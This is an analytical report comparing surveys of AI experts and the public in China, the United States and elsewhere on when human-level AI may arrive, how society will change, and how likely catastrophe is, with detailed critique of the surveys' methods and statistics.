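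Several questions, though not the Richter and AGI questions, concern only the United States. They cover the share of working hours in which people use generative AI, the number of white-collar jobs, the electricity that AI uses, the share of ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, and, in the 2026 survey, whether AI's overall impact over the next 20 years will be positive. On that last question, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public said yes. Even a split by region would be hard to interpret for these questions, since a panelist in Singapore who expects few white-collar job losses in the United States might expect many at home.

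## Surveys carried out in China

The AI Impacts surveys include researchers who took their first degree in China, wherever they now live, and LEAP has few members in Asia, so neither can show what AI specialists working in China expect. Two surveys carried out in China come closer, but most respondents to the first did not work in AI, and the second covered students and did not ask them to predict dates.

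### A thousand answers from 2021

Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Kang Sun, a research fellow in AI ethics, ran the first survey between May and July 2021 and published the results in 2023 in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*. They posted thirteen questions on a public platform, shared them through the messaging app WeChat, and received 1,032 valid responses. Respondents were anonymous and could skip questions, and 23% skipped the one about the benefits of strong AI. Because the link was open, there is no response rate, and we can't tell how far the respondents differ from people who saw the link and ignored it.

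AI scholars made up 14.2% of respondents and people in AI research and development another 14.7%, about 300 specialists in total. The rest worked in other natural sciences (27.3%), the humanities and social sciences (5.3%) or other professions (38.5%). Zeng and Sun also worked through four Chinese AI organisations to invite 63 experts with honours such as fellowships, whose answers they report separately.

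They defined artificial general intelligence as AI that can adapt to challenges in its environment and complete all the tasks that humans can, at a human level in every respect. They defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses humans in every respect, and used "strong AI" to cover both. Like the definition of HLMI, this one requires machines to do everything, but it doesn't require them to be cheaper than people. It is also unclear whether strong AI arrives with the first human-level system or only once superintelligence exists too.

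More than 76% of the AI specialists thought strong AI could be achieved, and Zeng and Sun found no significant difference between them and the other groups. They note that 75% of 80 fellows of the American-based Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave a similar answer about superintelligence in 2016. These results show no sign of a gap between China and the United States on whether such machines are possible.

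The other main answers were:

| View | All participants | Experts with honours |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI should be developed | 77% | 79% |
| Strong AI poses an existential risk to humans | 68% | 72% |
| Strong AI can coexist harmoniously with humans | 69% | 69% |
| Humans are willing to coexist harmoniously with strong AI | 69% | 76% |

The last column is based on about 62 people, so two or three answers make a difference of three or four percentage points. Support for development was lowest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, at 64% (35 of 55).

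If everyone answered both questions, at least 45% of participants thought both that strong AI poses an existential risk and that it should be developed. Zeng and Sun asked whether there was a risk, not how large it was, so someone who puts the chance of disaster at 1% could reasonably answer yes to both questions.

When participants described the risks in their own words, they most often mentioned losing control of strong AI, and some feared that it would destroy, rule or enslave humanity. Many also named unemployment, a wider gap between rich and poor, and unfairness. The experts with honours added that AI might compete with people for resources or attack those who don't share its ideology. Participants who thought strong AI was impossible often argued that machines can't have consciousness or emotions. Others gave its dangers as a reason, which suggests that some people answered whether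 strong AI should be built rather than whether it can be.

### What "around 90%" refers to

Zeng and Sun also asked when participants expected strong AI. The most popular answer was 2050, followed by "after 2120". They add in their summary that "around 90%" of participants considered the period after 2120 more promising. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, took this to mean that around 90% expected strong AI only after 2120, which can't be right if 2050 was the most popular answer.

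In total, 89.08% of participants chose a date, counting "after 2120" as one. The other 11% presumably answered "never".

Zeng and Sun wrongly compare this number with the dates from Walsh's survey, 2109 for AI experts and 2118 for roboticists, and conclude that Chinese scholars may expect strong AI somewhat later. Walsh's dates measure something different, the year by which the median respondent thought HLMI had a 90% chance of existing. A researcher who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2109 might well choose 2050 if asked for a single date. A hundred such researchers would give Walsh a date of 2109, while Zeng and Sun would record that 100% of them had chosen a date. The comparison is therefore no evidence that respondents in China expected strong AI later.

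Zeng and Sun also report that people in AI and other natural sciences were more likely to answer "never" than people in the humanities and other professions, but the difference seems small. Among the AI specialists, 87.88% chose a date, which leaves about 12% for "never". If everyone answered the question, about 10% of all other participants answered "never", and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

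Up to 24% of the AI specialists did not say that strong AI could be achieved, about twice the share who seem to have answered "never". Some of this group must therefore have chosen a date or skipped the question. Those who chose a date may have picked "after 2120" to mean "never".

The experts with honours answered an extra question about what level of animal intelligence AI could reach by 2030. About 27% thought there would be no autonomous AI (AI that adapts to challenges in its environment) by then, 21% chose the fruit fly and 16% the rat. Only three people, or 5%, chose humans. These experts answered in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and might answer differently now.

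### Students at Tsinghua and Peking universities

In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, the two most prestigious in China. They recruited through online platforms open only to current students and paid each participant between 3 and 20 yuan. Some of these students will become AI specialists, but many presumably study other subjects, because the platforms serve whole universities. The results are therefore weak evidence about the views of China's future AI researchers and don't show what current researchers think.

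| Statement | Agree | Neutral or uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| AI will be developed safely without US–China cooperation | 25.7% | 13.6% | 60.7% |
| Work on large AI systems should pause for at least six months | 35.2% | 21% | 43.3% |
| AI will eventually be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 17.5% | 32.6% |
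| AI could threaten the existence of the human race | 17.3% | 19.0% | 63.7% |

The students also ranked possible causes of human extinction. AI with goals that conflict with ours came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also put AI last when asked a nearly identical question, so this ranking isn't distinctively Chinese. When the students ranked only the risks from AI, existential risk got the second-most first-place votes, after surveillance.

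The 17% who saw a threat to humanity and the 68% in the 2021 survey don't show that concern in China collapsed, because the two surveys asked about different things. Zeng and Sun asked about machines at or above human level in everything. Corvino and Li asked about "machines with AI", and only half of their respondents agreed that AI would ever be more intelligent than people. It is also unclear exactly what Corvino and Li's students read, because the published question begins "How worried are you" but the reported answers range from strong agreement to strong disagreement.

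Corvino and Li acknowledge that students may have given answers they thought the authorities would approve of, particularly since they had to submit their WeChat IDs to be paid. The problem is most serious for the questions on regulation and cooperation with the United States, where the majority view matched the government's. The question of whether machines will outsmart people is less political. Students at Tsinghua, which leans more towards science, were less likely than those at Peking University to think machines will do so.

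The survey had no questions about when anything would happen. A student who expects superhuman AI in 2030 and one who expects it in 2300 would give the same answer, so the results don't show whether young people in China expect it soon.

### One phrase, two meanings

Zeng and Sun used the term "strong AI" and defined it. Many other Chinese sources use 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), which English texts usually translate as "artificial general intelligence". The first two characters mean "general-purpose", so the phrase can also describe a system that handles many tasks but doesn't match people at every one.

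The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, as the newsletter ChinaTalk showed in early 2025 in a staged debate about whether China was racing to build AGI. In spring 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, had called for the development of 通用人工智能. A couple of months later, an article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* referred to the meeting and explained the phrase by contrasting general-purpose AI with specialised AI. A reader in Washington might instead take the Politburo's call as a plan for human-level machines.

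Translating 通用人工智能 as "general-purpose AI" rather than "AGI" is no longer always safe. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, argues that this reading was reasonable for the government's language in 2017 but not for the Five-Year Plan of March 2026. The plan lists 通用人工智能 separately from 通用大模型, "general-purpose large models", which would be odd if the first phrase meant only general-purpose AI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, from October 2025, goes further, arguing that AGI is a core aim of the government. ChinaTalk had found the sceptical side of its debate stronger. This dispute is about the government's aims, which don't show when Chinese scientists expect AGI, since a government can fund a technology that its scientists think is fifty years away.

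AI leaders in China also disagree about what AGI means. According to ChinaTalk, Alibaba's chief executive has described AGI as able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities. This is a lower bar than HLMI. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* reports that Zhu Song-Chun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, describes AGI as an agent that learns step by step as a child does, and says that most company founders who talk about AGI use the word to raise money.

 

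A questionnaire that left the phrase undefined could therefore produce earlier or later dates than an English one. Respondents who took it to mean a versatile chatbot might say that it already exists, while those who share Zhu's view might say that it requires a machine that grows up. The same problem affects "intelligence explosion". According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the party journal *Qiushi* warned in November 2026 that AI could threaten human survival in an "智能爆发", which some Chinese readers understand more loosely as an "intelligence burst".

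### What Chinese scientists have said

Few prominent Chinese scientists have given dates for AGI. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is an exception. Logogram reports that in 2015 he expected AGI in around 2045, and that in 2024 he said AI would be able to do anything humans can in twenty years. His date hardly changed over those nine years, even though ChatGPT was released during them.

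Others describe the stages they expect AI to go through without giving dates. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, thinks AI must learn first from people, then from acting in virtual worlds, and finally from acting in the physical world through a body. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also makes physical interaction the last stage. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, also considers physical interaction crucial, but expects large models to remain the foundation. Qian contrasts these views with the common Silicon Valley expectation that AI will improve itself mainly by writing software, and argues that self-improvement would be much slower if it involved robots and the physical world.

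Her argument suggests long timelines, but it rests on how scientists think AGI will come about, not on dates they have given. She also notes that Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips and a strong robotics industry, which gives them a reason to favour theories in which computing power matters less. American companies have the opposite incentive.

Some people in the industry seem to expect change sooner. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the AI company DeepSeek, writes kernels, the low-level programs that make models run efficiently on chips. In September 2026 he wrote that AI would probably match his own work within six months to a year, as quoted in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. His forecast covers only one skill, and he could still expect surgeons to keep their jobs for decades. Jie Cai, who studies AI safety at Tsinghua, said that he and his colleagues still think AI is at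 a very early stage, according to Minval Politika's *Китай не боится «конца света» в сфере ИИ*, a summary of a *New York Times* report.

The impression of jacquesthibs is that Chinese AI companies take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. That would fit the scepticism about an intelligence explosion that a professor in China described to Field and colleagues.

These statements show that views vary, but not how common each view is, because journalists and analysts quote people who are prominent or have said something striking. Logogram adds that Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting the party in public, although they have considerable freedom where it has not settled on a position. Silence is also hard to interpret. Qian points out that MiniMax, a company its Chinese peers widely see as having no AGI ambitions, claimed in February 2026 that AI was already generating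 80% of its new code.

### Whether this matches the conference surveys

The date chosen most often in the 2021 survey was 2050, which was 29 years away. In 2016, the conference authors who had studied in China gave HLMI a 50% chance within 28 years. These figures are close but not directly comparable, because the 2016 figure is a median. The 2021 median could be well beyond 2050, since so many respondents chose "after 2120". Huang's forecast of 2045 is also close to the Asian group's 2016 forecast of 2046, but it is only one person's forecast.

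The Chinese surveys neither confirm nor contradict the finding that researchers who studied in Asia expect human-level machines sooner, because that finding compares regions and people in North America weren't asked the same questions in either survey. If respondents in China typically expected strong AI in 2060, for example, similar Americans might have said 2050 or 2090.

The populations are also very different. Anyone with the link could answer Zeng and Sun's questions, and 71% of respondents were not AI specialists, whereas the conference authors were. Many of the Asian group had moved abroad for a career in AI, and people who do so may expect more from the technology than classmates who stayed. Not everyone in that group had studied in China.

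No known survey of Chinese AI researchers dates from 2025 or 2026. A useful one would ask the HLMI question of conference authors who studied in China, both those who still work there and those who left, and randomly assign bilingual respondents to a Chinese or an English version. If those who stayed gave dates as early as those who left, emigration would be a poor explanation for the regional gap. If the two versions produced different dates, translation would account for part of any difference between Chinese and English surveys.

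## International surveys of policy and technology experts

Since 2024, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Elon University and a United Nations advisory body have each surveyed experts from several continents about AI. Most respondents work in fields such as foreign policy, law, business or civil society rather than AI research. The questions mainly concern who will control AI, how much it will change people's lives and what harm it will do, rather than when machines will match human abilities.

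### Who will be able to build frontier AI in 2035

CFR, an American think tank, received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June 2026 and published the results that July. As Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, explain, respondents placed the world of 2035 on two sliders. One ran from two or three actors able to build frontier AI, the most advanced systems of the day, to dozens of them. The other ran from common rules that bind all major countries to a separate, competing framework in each. Together the sliders produce four possible worlds, which have these names in the questionnaire, the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI and the Next Global Order*:

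| | Coherent rules | Fragmented rules |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors can build frontier AI | Regulated Bipolarity | Contested Hegemony |
| Many actors can build it | Inclusive Governance | Fragmented Multipolarity |

More than 80% of respondents leaned toward fragmented rules, with a median answer of 29 on a scale where 100 means full coherence. They were split over who will be able to build the technology, with 54% leaning toward many actors and 46% toward few. Only 10% chose a position between 40 and 60. Since fewer than 20% leaned toward coherent rules, at least 34% must have placed 2035 in Fragmented Multipolarity and at least 26% in Contested Hegemony.

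These answers don't show how capable respondents expect AI to be. Respondents read at the start that by 2035 "the frontier will have advanced considerably," and that "frontier" meant whatever was most advanced at the time. Someone who expects slightly better chatbots could therefore give the same answers on both sliders as someone who expects machines that outperform people at everything.

CFR also named seven events and asked how each would change respondents' estimates if it happened within three years. Brandt and Segal report these effects on who can build frontier AI:

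| Event | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| An open-source model matches the frontier | More than 65% expect wider spread |
| Countries in the Global South pool computing power and train their own frontier models | More than 65% expect wider spread |
| A state takes control of a leading AI laboratory | More than 60% expect concentration |
| A serious AI accident | More than 60% expect concentration |
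| A conflict or acute crisis between the United States and China | 53% expect concentration |
| A binding international treaty | 43% expect concentration |
| Large protests against AI | 54% expect little effect |

On governance, more than 70% thought that a serious accident would lead to more coherent rules, and 53% thought that a conflict between the United States and China would fragment them. Respondents took protests more seriously as an influence on governance, with 44% expecting them to make the rules more coherent and 35% expecting little effect. The protest question is the closest any of these surveys comes to Jedlička's idea that public reactions could redirect AI before it reaches a technical threshold, but respondents judged only the effect of protests, not their likelihood.

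The Council on Foreign Relations' summary of its survey, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, claims more than the survey answers support in two places. It says more than 70% called an accident "the most likely trigger for change," but respondents rated each event separately and did not pick the likeliest. It also says 64% believed the Global South will benefit only if developers move away from models that need enormous amounts of data, energy and computing power. The matching option in the questionnaire was that AI becomes a general-purpose technology "accessible at low cost," which could also happen if today's laboratories cut their prices.

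Brandt and Segal do find one large difference within the sample, and it is between age groups. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected frontier AI to stay concentrated, compared with 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 32% of those aged 65 or older. With 65 people in the youngest of these groups and 95 in the oldest, chance would very rarely produce so large a gap. It also decides the headline. If we leave out the people aged 65 or older, about 57% of the rest expect concentration, and the small majority for wider spread disappears. If region matters as much as age, the mix of countries could decide a result in the same way, but CFR's sample is too American for anyone to find out. Of the 232 people who described themselves, 84% were in North America, 5% in Europe and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific. Another 6% chose "other or global", and each remaining region had two people at most. (CFR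 asked for a region, not a country.)

### How deep the change will be

Elon University has canvassed technology experts for two decades, for most of that time with the Pew Research Center. For *Being Human in 2035* (2025), the university's Imagining the Digital Future Center invited more than 2,000 people around the start of 2025, and 301 answered at least one question. The researchers call the survey "nonscientific" because the sample is not random. It also has no exact response rate because invitees could share the link.

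One question comes closer to a societal discontinuity than anything in the AI Impacts surveys. Respondents chose the most likely amount of change over the next decade in the capacities and behaviour of "digitally connected people":

| Amount of change by 2035 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Inconsequential | 3% |
| Barely perceptible | 5% |
| Moderate and noticeable | 31% |
| Considerable ("deep and meaningful") | 38% |
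| Dramatic ("fundamental, revolutionary") | 23% |

The top answer describes change that is both large and fast, so we could read the 23% as the share of respondents who expect something like a discontinuity, but not as the probability of one. The question is also about individuals, and a society's institutions might change much more or much less than its people. Respondents had just rated how "the coming Humanity-Plus-AI future" would affect twelve human traits, from empathy to curiosity. That wording implies that a profound change is coming, which may have pushed some people towards the higher answers.

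Half of the respondents expected AI to change what it means to be human for better and worse in about equal measure. Another 23% expected the change to be mostly for the worse, and 16% expected it to be mostly for the better.

A year later the centre invited more than 4,000 experts, of whom 386 answered at least one question. Anderson and Rainie (2026), in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, again call the canvassing non-scientific. They report that 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and in society's main systems within ten years, while 13% thought that level of change was 20 to 30 years away. Someone who expects AI to handle most customer service and draft most office documents by 2036 could agree that its role will be "significantly larger" without expecting society to change fundamentally.

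In another result, 56% of respondents said AI would "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. This wording covers both control and the kind of influence a navigation app already has on which road a driver takes, so the result doesn't show how many respondents expected anything stronger than that. It also has no fixed date, since respondents were describing whatever time they expected AI to be significantly more advanced. The 2025 and 2026 questions differ too much to show whether experts came to expect deeper change between the two canvassings.

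Some of the disagreement is about access. Anderson and Rainie quote Trust Matsilele, a journalism lecturer, who does not expect AI to play a significant role globally, partly because many people lack digital access and skills. The 2025 question about the amount of change covered only people who are already online, so it could not have captured this objection.

### Pace and harm over eighteen months

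The United Nations survey has the most balanced sample of the three. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, reports the results of the body's AI Risk Global Pulse Check, which 348 experts from 68 countries answered between 13 and 25 May 2024. About 36% reported technical expertise in training or developing AI.

The questions covered only the following 18 months, to November 2025. Overall, 74% of respondents expected technical change in AI to speed up compared with the previous three months, and 89% expected the same of adoption. These forecasts concern only the direction of change, so a respondent who thought human-level AI was a century away could still have expected more new models in 2025 than in early 2024.

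The advisory body compares respondents by nationality, using the UN's regional groups. Half were nationals of countries in the Western European and Others Group, which also includes the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye. Nationals of other countries were more likely to expect technical change to speed up, and 41% of them expected a *substantial* acceleration in adoption, compared with 28% of the Western European and Others Group. The advisory body calls this difference slight, but if there were no real difference between the groups, a random sample of this size would show a gap this large only about 1% of the time.

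This fits the finding that researchers who studied in Asia expect human-level machines sooner, but supports it only very weakly, because Africans outnumber Asians among the non-Western respondents and the question was about the next year and a half.

Asked about harm, 71% were concerned or very concerned that AI would do substantially more serious or widespread damage within 18 months. The table gives average concern on a scale from 1 to 5, first overall and then for one of 14 specific harms, autonomous actions that nobody intended, such as people losing control of AI agents:

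| Nationality | People | Overall concern | Unintended autonomous actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western group | 175 | 3.93 | 2.95 |
| Africa | 67 | 4.26 | 3.32 |
| Asia-Pacific | 63 | 3.79 | 3.31 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 30 | 4.07 | 3.33 |
| Eastern Europe | 13 | 4.00 | 2.85 |

In the second-last column, the African and Asia-Pacific averages are almost half a point apart, with the Western average between them. That gap is probably not due to chance, though the one between Asia-Pacific and the West easily could be. Comparing the Western group with all other respondents combined hides most of this variation. The non-Western respondents average about 4.04, only a tenth of a point above the Western group. That difference is too small to be meaningful, especially as the advisory body reports two different overall averages, 3.98 and 3.93, and its percentages imply a third, 3.89.

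In the last column, by contrast, the three larger non-Western groups gave almost identical ratings, about a third of a point above the Western group's. So respondents from Asia and the Pacific were, if anything, less worried than Westerners about AI in general and more worried about AI acting on its own. But this gap is one of the two largest among 14 harms, and the largest of many gaps tend to be partly due to chance. All five groups also rated autonomous actions among their lowest concerns. The highest concern was damage to the integrity of information, which concerned 78% of respondents.

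Ratings differed more by gender than by region. Women rated all 14 harms higher than men did, by 0.35 points on average, while non-Western respondents rated them only 0.13 points higher than Western ones. The advisory body had nearly equal numbers of men and women in both regional groups, so gender can't explain its regional results. Readers could easily mistake one difference for the other in a less balanced survey, such as CFR's, where 68% of those who gave their gender were men.

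In August 2024 the UN team ran a smaller survey on the benefits of AI, which 121 people answered. Its questions covered richer and poorer countries separately, which makes it possible to separate the place a forecast is about from the place the forecaster comes from. On a scale where 2 means a minor positive contribution and 3 a positive one, respondents expected AI's contribution to economic activity over the next three years to average 2.96 in richer countries and 2.40 in poorer ones. For scientific discovery the figures were 3.25 and 2.29. Only people who said they knew poorer countries well answered for those countries, so part of the difference may come from who answered. Still, the results suggest that experts in Nairobi and San Francisco might disagree about whether AI will transform society because each is thinking of the society they live in.

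### What makes a survey global

All three organisations present their samples as international. Brandt and Segal refer to voices "from around the world", Anderson and Rainie to "global technology experts", and the UN survey has "Global" in its name. The number of countries is a poor measure of how international a sample is, because a single respondent can add a country. The UN survey had 348 respondents from 68 countries, but so would a survey of 281 Americans and one person from each of 67 other countries, which would be 81% American. The actual UN sample was far less concentrated, with 21% from the United States, but seven countries still supplied 45% of its respondents.

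A better test is how large a regional difference would have to be before the survey could detect it. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is about evenly split, a difference between two groups of n₁ and n₂ people becomes statistically significant at roughly

1.96 × √(0.25/n₁ + 0.25/n₂).

The table applies this to North America and Asia. CFR and Elon recorded where respondents were, while the UN recorded their nationality. The Asian figures for CFR and Elon are upper limits because neither published an exact number.

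| Survey | People with a known region | North America | Asia and the Pacific | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR, 2026 | 232 | 195 (84%) | at most 10 | 32 points |
| Elon, 2025 | 225 | 144 (64%) | at most 29 | 20 points |
| UN, 2024 | 348 | 86 (25%) | 63 | 16 points |

If 60% of North Americans in the CFR survey gave some answer and 35% of Asians did, the difference could still be due to chance. It would also hardly affect the published total, because 84% of the sample is in North America. Even a 30-point gap between North Americans and everyone else would put the overall figure less than five points from the North American one. CFR's results are therefore useful, but best read as the views of its mostly American network on the world.

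Elon's 2025 sample allows a rough comparison between North America and Europe. Europe accounted for 24% of the people who gave a location, or about 54. The remaining 13% came from the rest of the world, so a difference between them and North Americans would be hard to attribute to any particular place. Of the three surveys, only the UN's provides much information about Asia or Africa. Because it records nationality, it also suits a comparison with the AI Impacts surveys, which use the region of a first degree as a proxy for country of origin. But its Asia-Pacific group includes only 14 people from China and 16 from India.

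Elon's sample was mostly North American because its invitation list was. Elon had built the list up from its earlier studies, and in 2025, 38% of the people on it were outside North America. The share was almost the same among respondents who gave a location, so more replies would not have made the sample less North American. CFR wrote to its own members and to a network of foreign policy institutes around the world, but 84% of its sample was still in North America.

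The UN team also began with its own contacts, but kept inviting people from less represented regions while the survey was open, using referrals and regional networks. This produced a much broader sample in under two weeks. Nationality may overstate that breadth, because 38 of the 173 non-Western nationals lived in Western countries. Many of the others were recruited through the same UN networks as their Western colleagues, and may have more in common with them than with other professionals in their own countries.

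## What regional differences say about perceived risk

Researchers who studied in Asia expect human-level machines sooner than those who studied in North America, but we need both groups' answers about danger to know whether the first group also considers AI more dangerous. An earlier date leaves society, regulators and developers less time to solve safety problems, as Portfolio points out in its report on the December 2024 survey. But someone may also expect the technology soon because they see few obstacles of any kind, including obstacles to making it safe.

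### Five per cent, then ten

In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave nearly every participant one of three questions about catastrophe. The general version asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Another specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and a third added a 100-year limit.

| Version | People | Gave 10% or more | Median |
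|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| Through loss of control | 661 | 51% | 10% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |

Loss of control is only one way the general event could happen, so it can't be more likely than the event itself. But the median answer was 10% for loss of control and 5% for the general event. The two groups answered much alike, since 51% of those asked about loss of control gave 10% or more, compared with 47% of those asked the general version. With a median of 5%, at most 3% of the general group can have given an answer between 5% and 10%. If slightly more of that group had answered 10% instead of 5%, its median would have doubled.

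The mean answer to the general version of the question was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). This mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high probabilities.

Portfolio reports a December 2024 median of 10% and an average of 18.3% for the general version. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives the same median and rounds the average to 18%. The average rose by about two points in a year, and across all three versions the share who gave 10% or more rose from about 47% to 51%. Researchers became somewhat more worried, but it would be misleading to say that their estimate of the risk doubled, because the median only moved from one round number to the next.

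These estimates also cover both extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. Most researchers worry more about other risks than about extinction, and a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes. In the 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question.

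Opinion may have shifted since December 2024, when 34% of researchers said faster progress would make them most optimistic and another 34% said slower progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. However, the questions differ, because a person can feel hopeful about slower progress without wanting anyone to enforce it.

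### Why the 2% from 2019 doesn't belong in the series

The median respondent to the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues gave a 2% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. The question differed from those that produced the 5% and 10% in later surveys, so the three figures are not evidence of a steep rise.

In 2019, respondents assigned probabilities totaling 100% to the same five long-run outcomes as in 2023, again assuming that human-level machines will exist. The question gave extinction only as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome and did not mention disempowerment. Someone who imagines people living comfortably under the control of machines might call that disempowerment but classify it as "on balance bad" rather than "extremely bad".

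The assumption that human-level machines will exist makes the comparison harder still. Suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 10% chance that they would cause extinction if they did. She should answer 10% when told to assume that they will exist, and 8% without the assumption if she thinks no lesser AI could cause extinction. Grace and colleagues asked both kinds of question in 2023, but the average answer was lower with the assumption (9% for an "extremely bad" outcome) than without it (16.2% for extinction or disempowerment). Part of the difference may come from the second question's wider definition, and part from the first question's format, since respondents who must divide 100% among five outcomes have less left for the worst one.

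Comparing answers to the five-outcome question with each other is safer. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019, and 5% again in 2022 and 2023. This comparison is still imperfect, because most of the 2019 respondents were considering the weaker definition of human-level machines. One sentence in Zhang and colleagues' supplement also reads as if 2% of respondents had said that such machines could lead to extinction. The 2% is the median probability, and the share of people who considered extinction possible must have been much larger.

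### More worried on one question, more hopeful on another

The most direct evidence on region and perceived risk is in an appendix to the 2023 survey. People who had studied in Asia gave a median probability of 10% for human extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had studied in North America or Europe. This fits the idea that people who expect human-level machines sooner also consider them more dangerous.

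The same appendix gives the median answers to the five-outcome question, and these point the other way:

| Long-run outcome of HLMI | Studied in Asia | Studied in North America | Studied elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% |

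All three groups gave the worst outcome the same median probability. Otherwise, the Asian group was more optimistic. Its medians for the two good outcomes add up to 45% and those for the two bad ones to 15%, compared with 35% and 20% for the North American group. (Medians don't strictly add up, so these sums are only a rough guide.)

The regional difference on extinction risk may be small. As explained above, medians of 5% and 10% could come from two groups in which 48% and 51% of people gave at least 10%, or from groups that disagree much more. Grace and colleagues don't report a statistical test or group sizes for this comparison, or say which version of the question it uses. If it uses the general version, and the regional mix was the same as for the HLMI question, about 510 respondents had studied in Asia and 340 in North America. The shares who gave 10% or more would have to differ by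 about seven percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

Another reason not to rely too heavily on this appendix is that one of its tables is probably wrong. In that table, 71% of the 1,113 people who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, as did 34% of the 621 who had thought little about it. That is about 1,000 people, but only about 1,030 of all 2,704 respondents gave even 10% or more, which would leave almost nobody among the other 970. The regional medians fit the overall results much better, although the one for extinction appears in only one sentence.

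If both regional results are right, people who studied in Asia expect more good from AI overall but also give a higher probability of catastrophe when asked about it separately. The 2024 UN survey found a similar pattern. Respondents from Asia and the Pacific were no more worried than Westerners about AI in general, but they were more worried about AI acting on its own. Both results are weak evidence, even together, but they are a reason for surveys to ask about specific dangers as well as AI as a whole.

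Zhang and colleagues compared answers about good and bad outcomes by survey year and by definition, not by region. Neither Portfolio nor SMARTmania gives regional figures for 2024. These sources therefore don't show whether the regional difference on extinction existed before 2023 or has lasted since.

### Do people who expect AI sooner fear it more?

A comparison of regions can't show whether the individuals who expect AI to transform society sooner also see more risk in it. Even if the Asian group gives earlier dates and higher risks on average, the people in it who give the earliest dates may see the least risk.

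Zhang and colleagues tested whether people's forecast dates were related to how good or bad they expected the outcome to be, scored from −2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good). The regression coefficient on this score was −0.028, which means that people who scored one point higher put human-level machines about 3% closer. That is practically no relationship, although a moderate one could go undetected in a sample of 289 people. The score also covers the whole range of outcomes, so it is a weak measure of fear of extinction in particular.

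Forecast dates and perceived risk have also not moved together over time. Between 2019 and 2022, the forecast for human-level machines stayed at 2060, but the average probability of an extremely bad outcome doubled from 7% to 14%. By 2023, the forecast had moved 13 years closer, but the average probability had fallen to 9%. Some of that fall may reflect who answered, since 73% of respondents finished the survey in 2022 and 95% did in 2023. The 2019 survey also used a different definition. Still, if earlier forecast dates reliably came with higher perceived risk, the average should have risen when the forecast moved 13 years closer.

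The small Cybernews poll of October 2026 also includes people who expect AI soon without expecting harm. According to Playtech, 46.6% of respondents thought that artificial general intelligence already existed or would within two years, while 29.1% expected AI to affect humanity badly in the long run. Even if all the pessimists were in the first group, more than a third of that group did not expect a bad outcome. "Danger" needs a definition because people can take a risk seriously and still think that things will probably go well. In the same poll, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible.

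The 2023 answers allow a much better test. At least 1,573 people must have answered both the HLMI question and one of the extinction questions, because so few participants did not answer an extinction question. Grace and colleagues have published their anonymised data, so other researchers could check whether people who gave earlier dates for HLMI also gave higher probabilities of extinction. If the file includes the region of people's first degree, they could also check whether this relationship is the same for people who studied in Asia and in North America. Until someone does this, only one regional median supports the inference that people who expect HLMI sooner think it more dangerous, and several results count against it.

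### Why public opinion is no substitute

There is little regional evidence on how experts view AI, and polls of the public are an unreliable substitute because experts and the public in the same country can disagree widely. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited by Portfolio, 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults.

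Among Americans, too, expecting AI sooner does not necessarily mean fearing it more. The public seems to expect slower change than experts do and to feel worse about it. In the LEAP survey, experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%.

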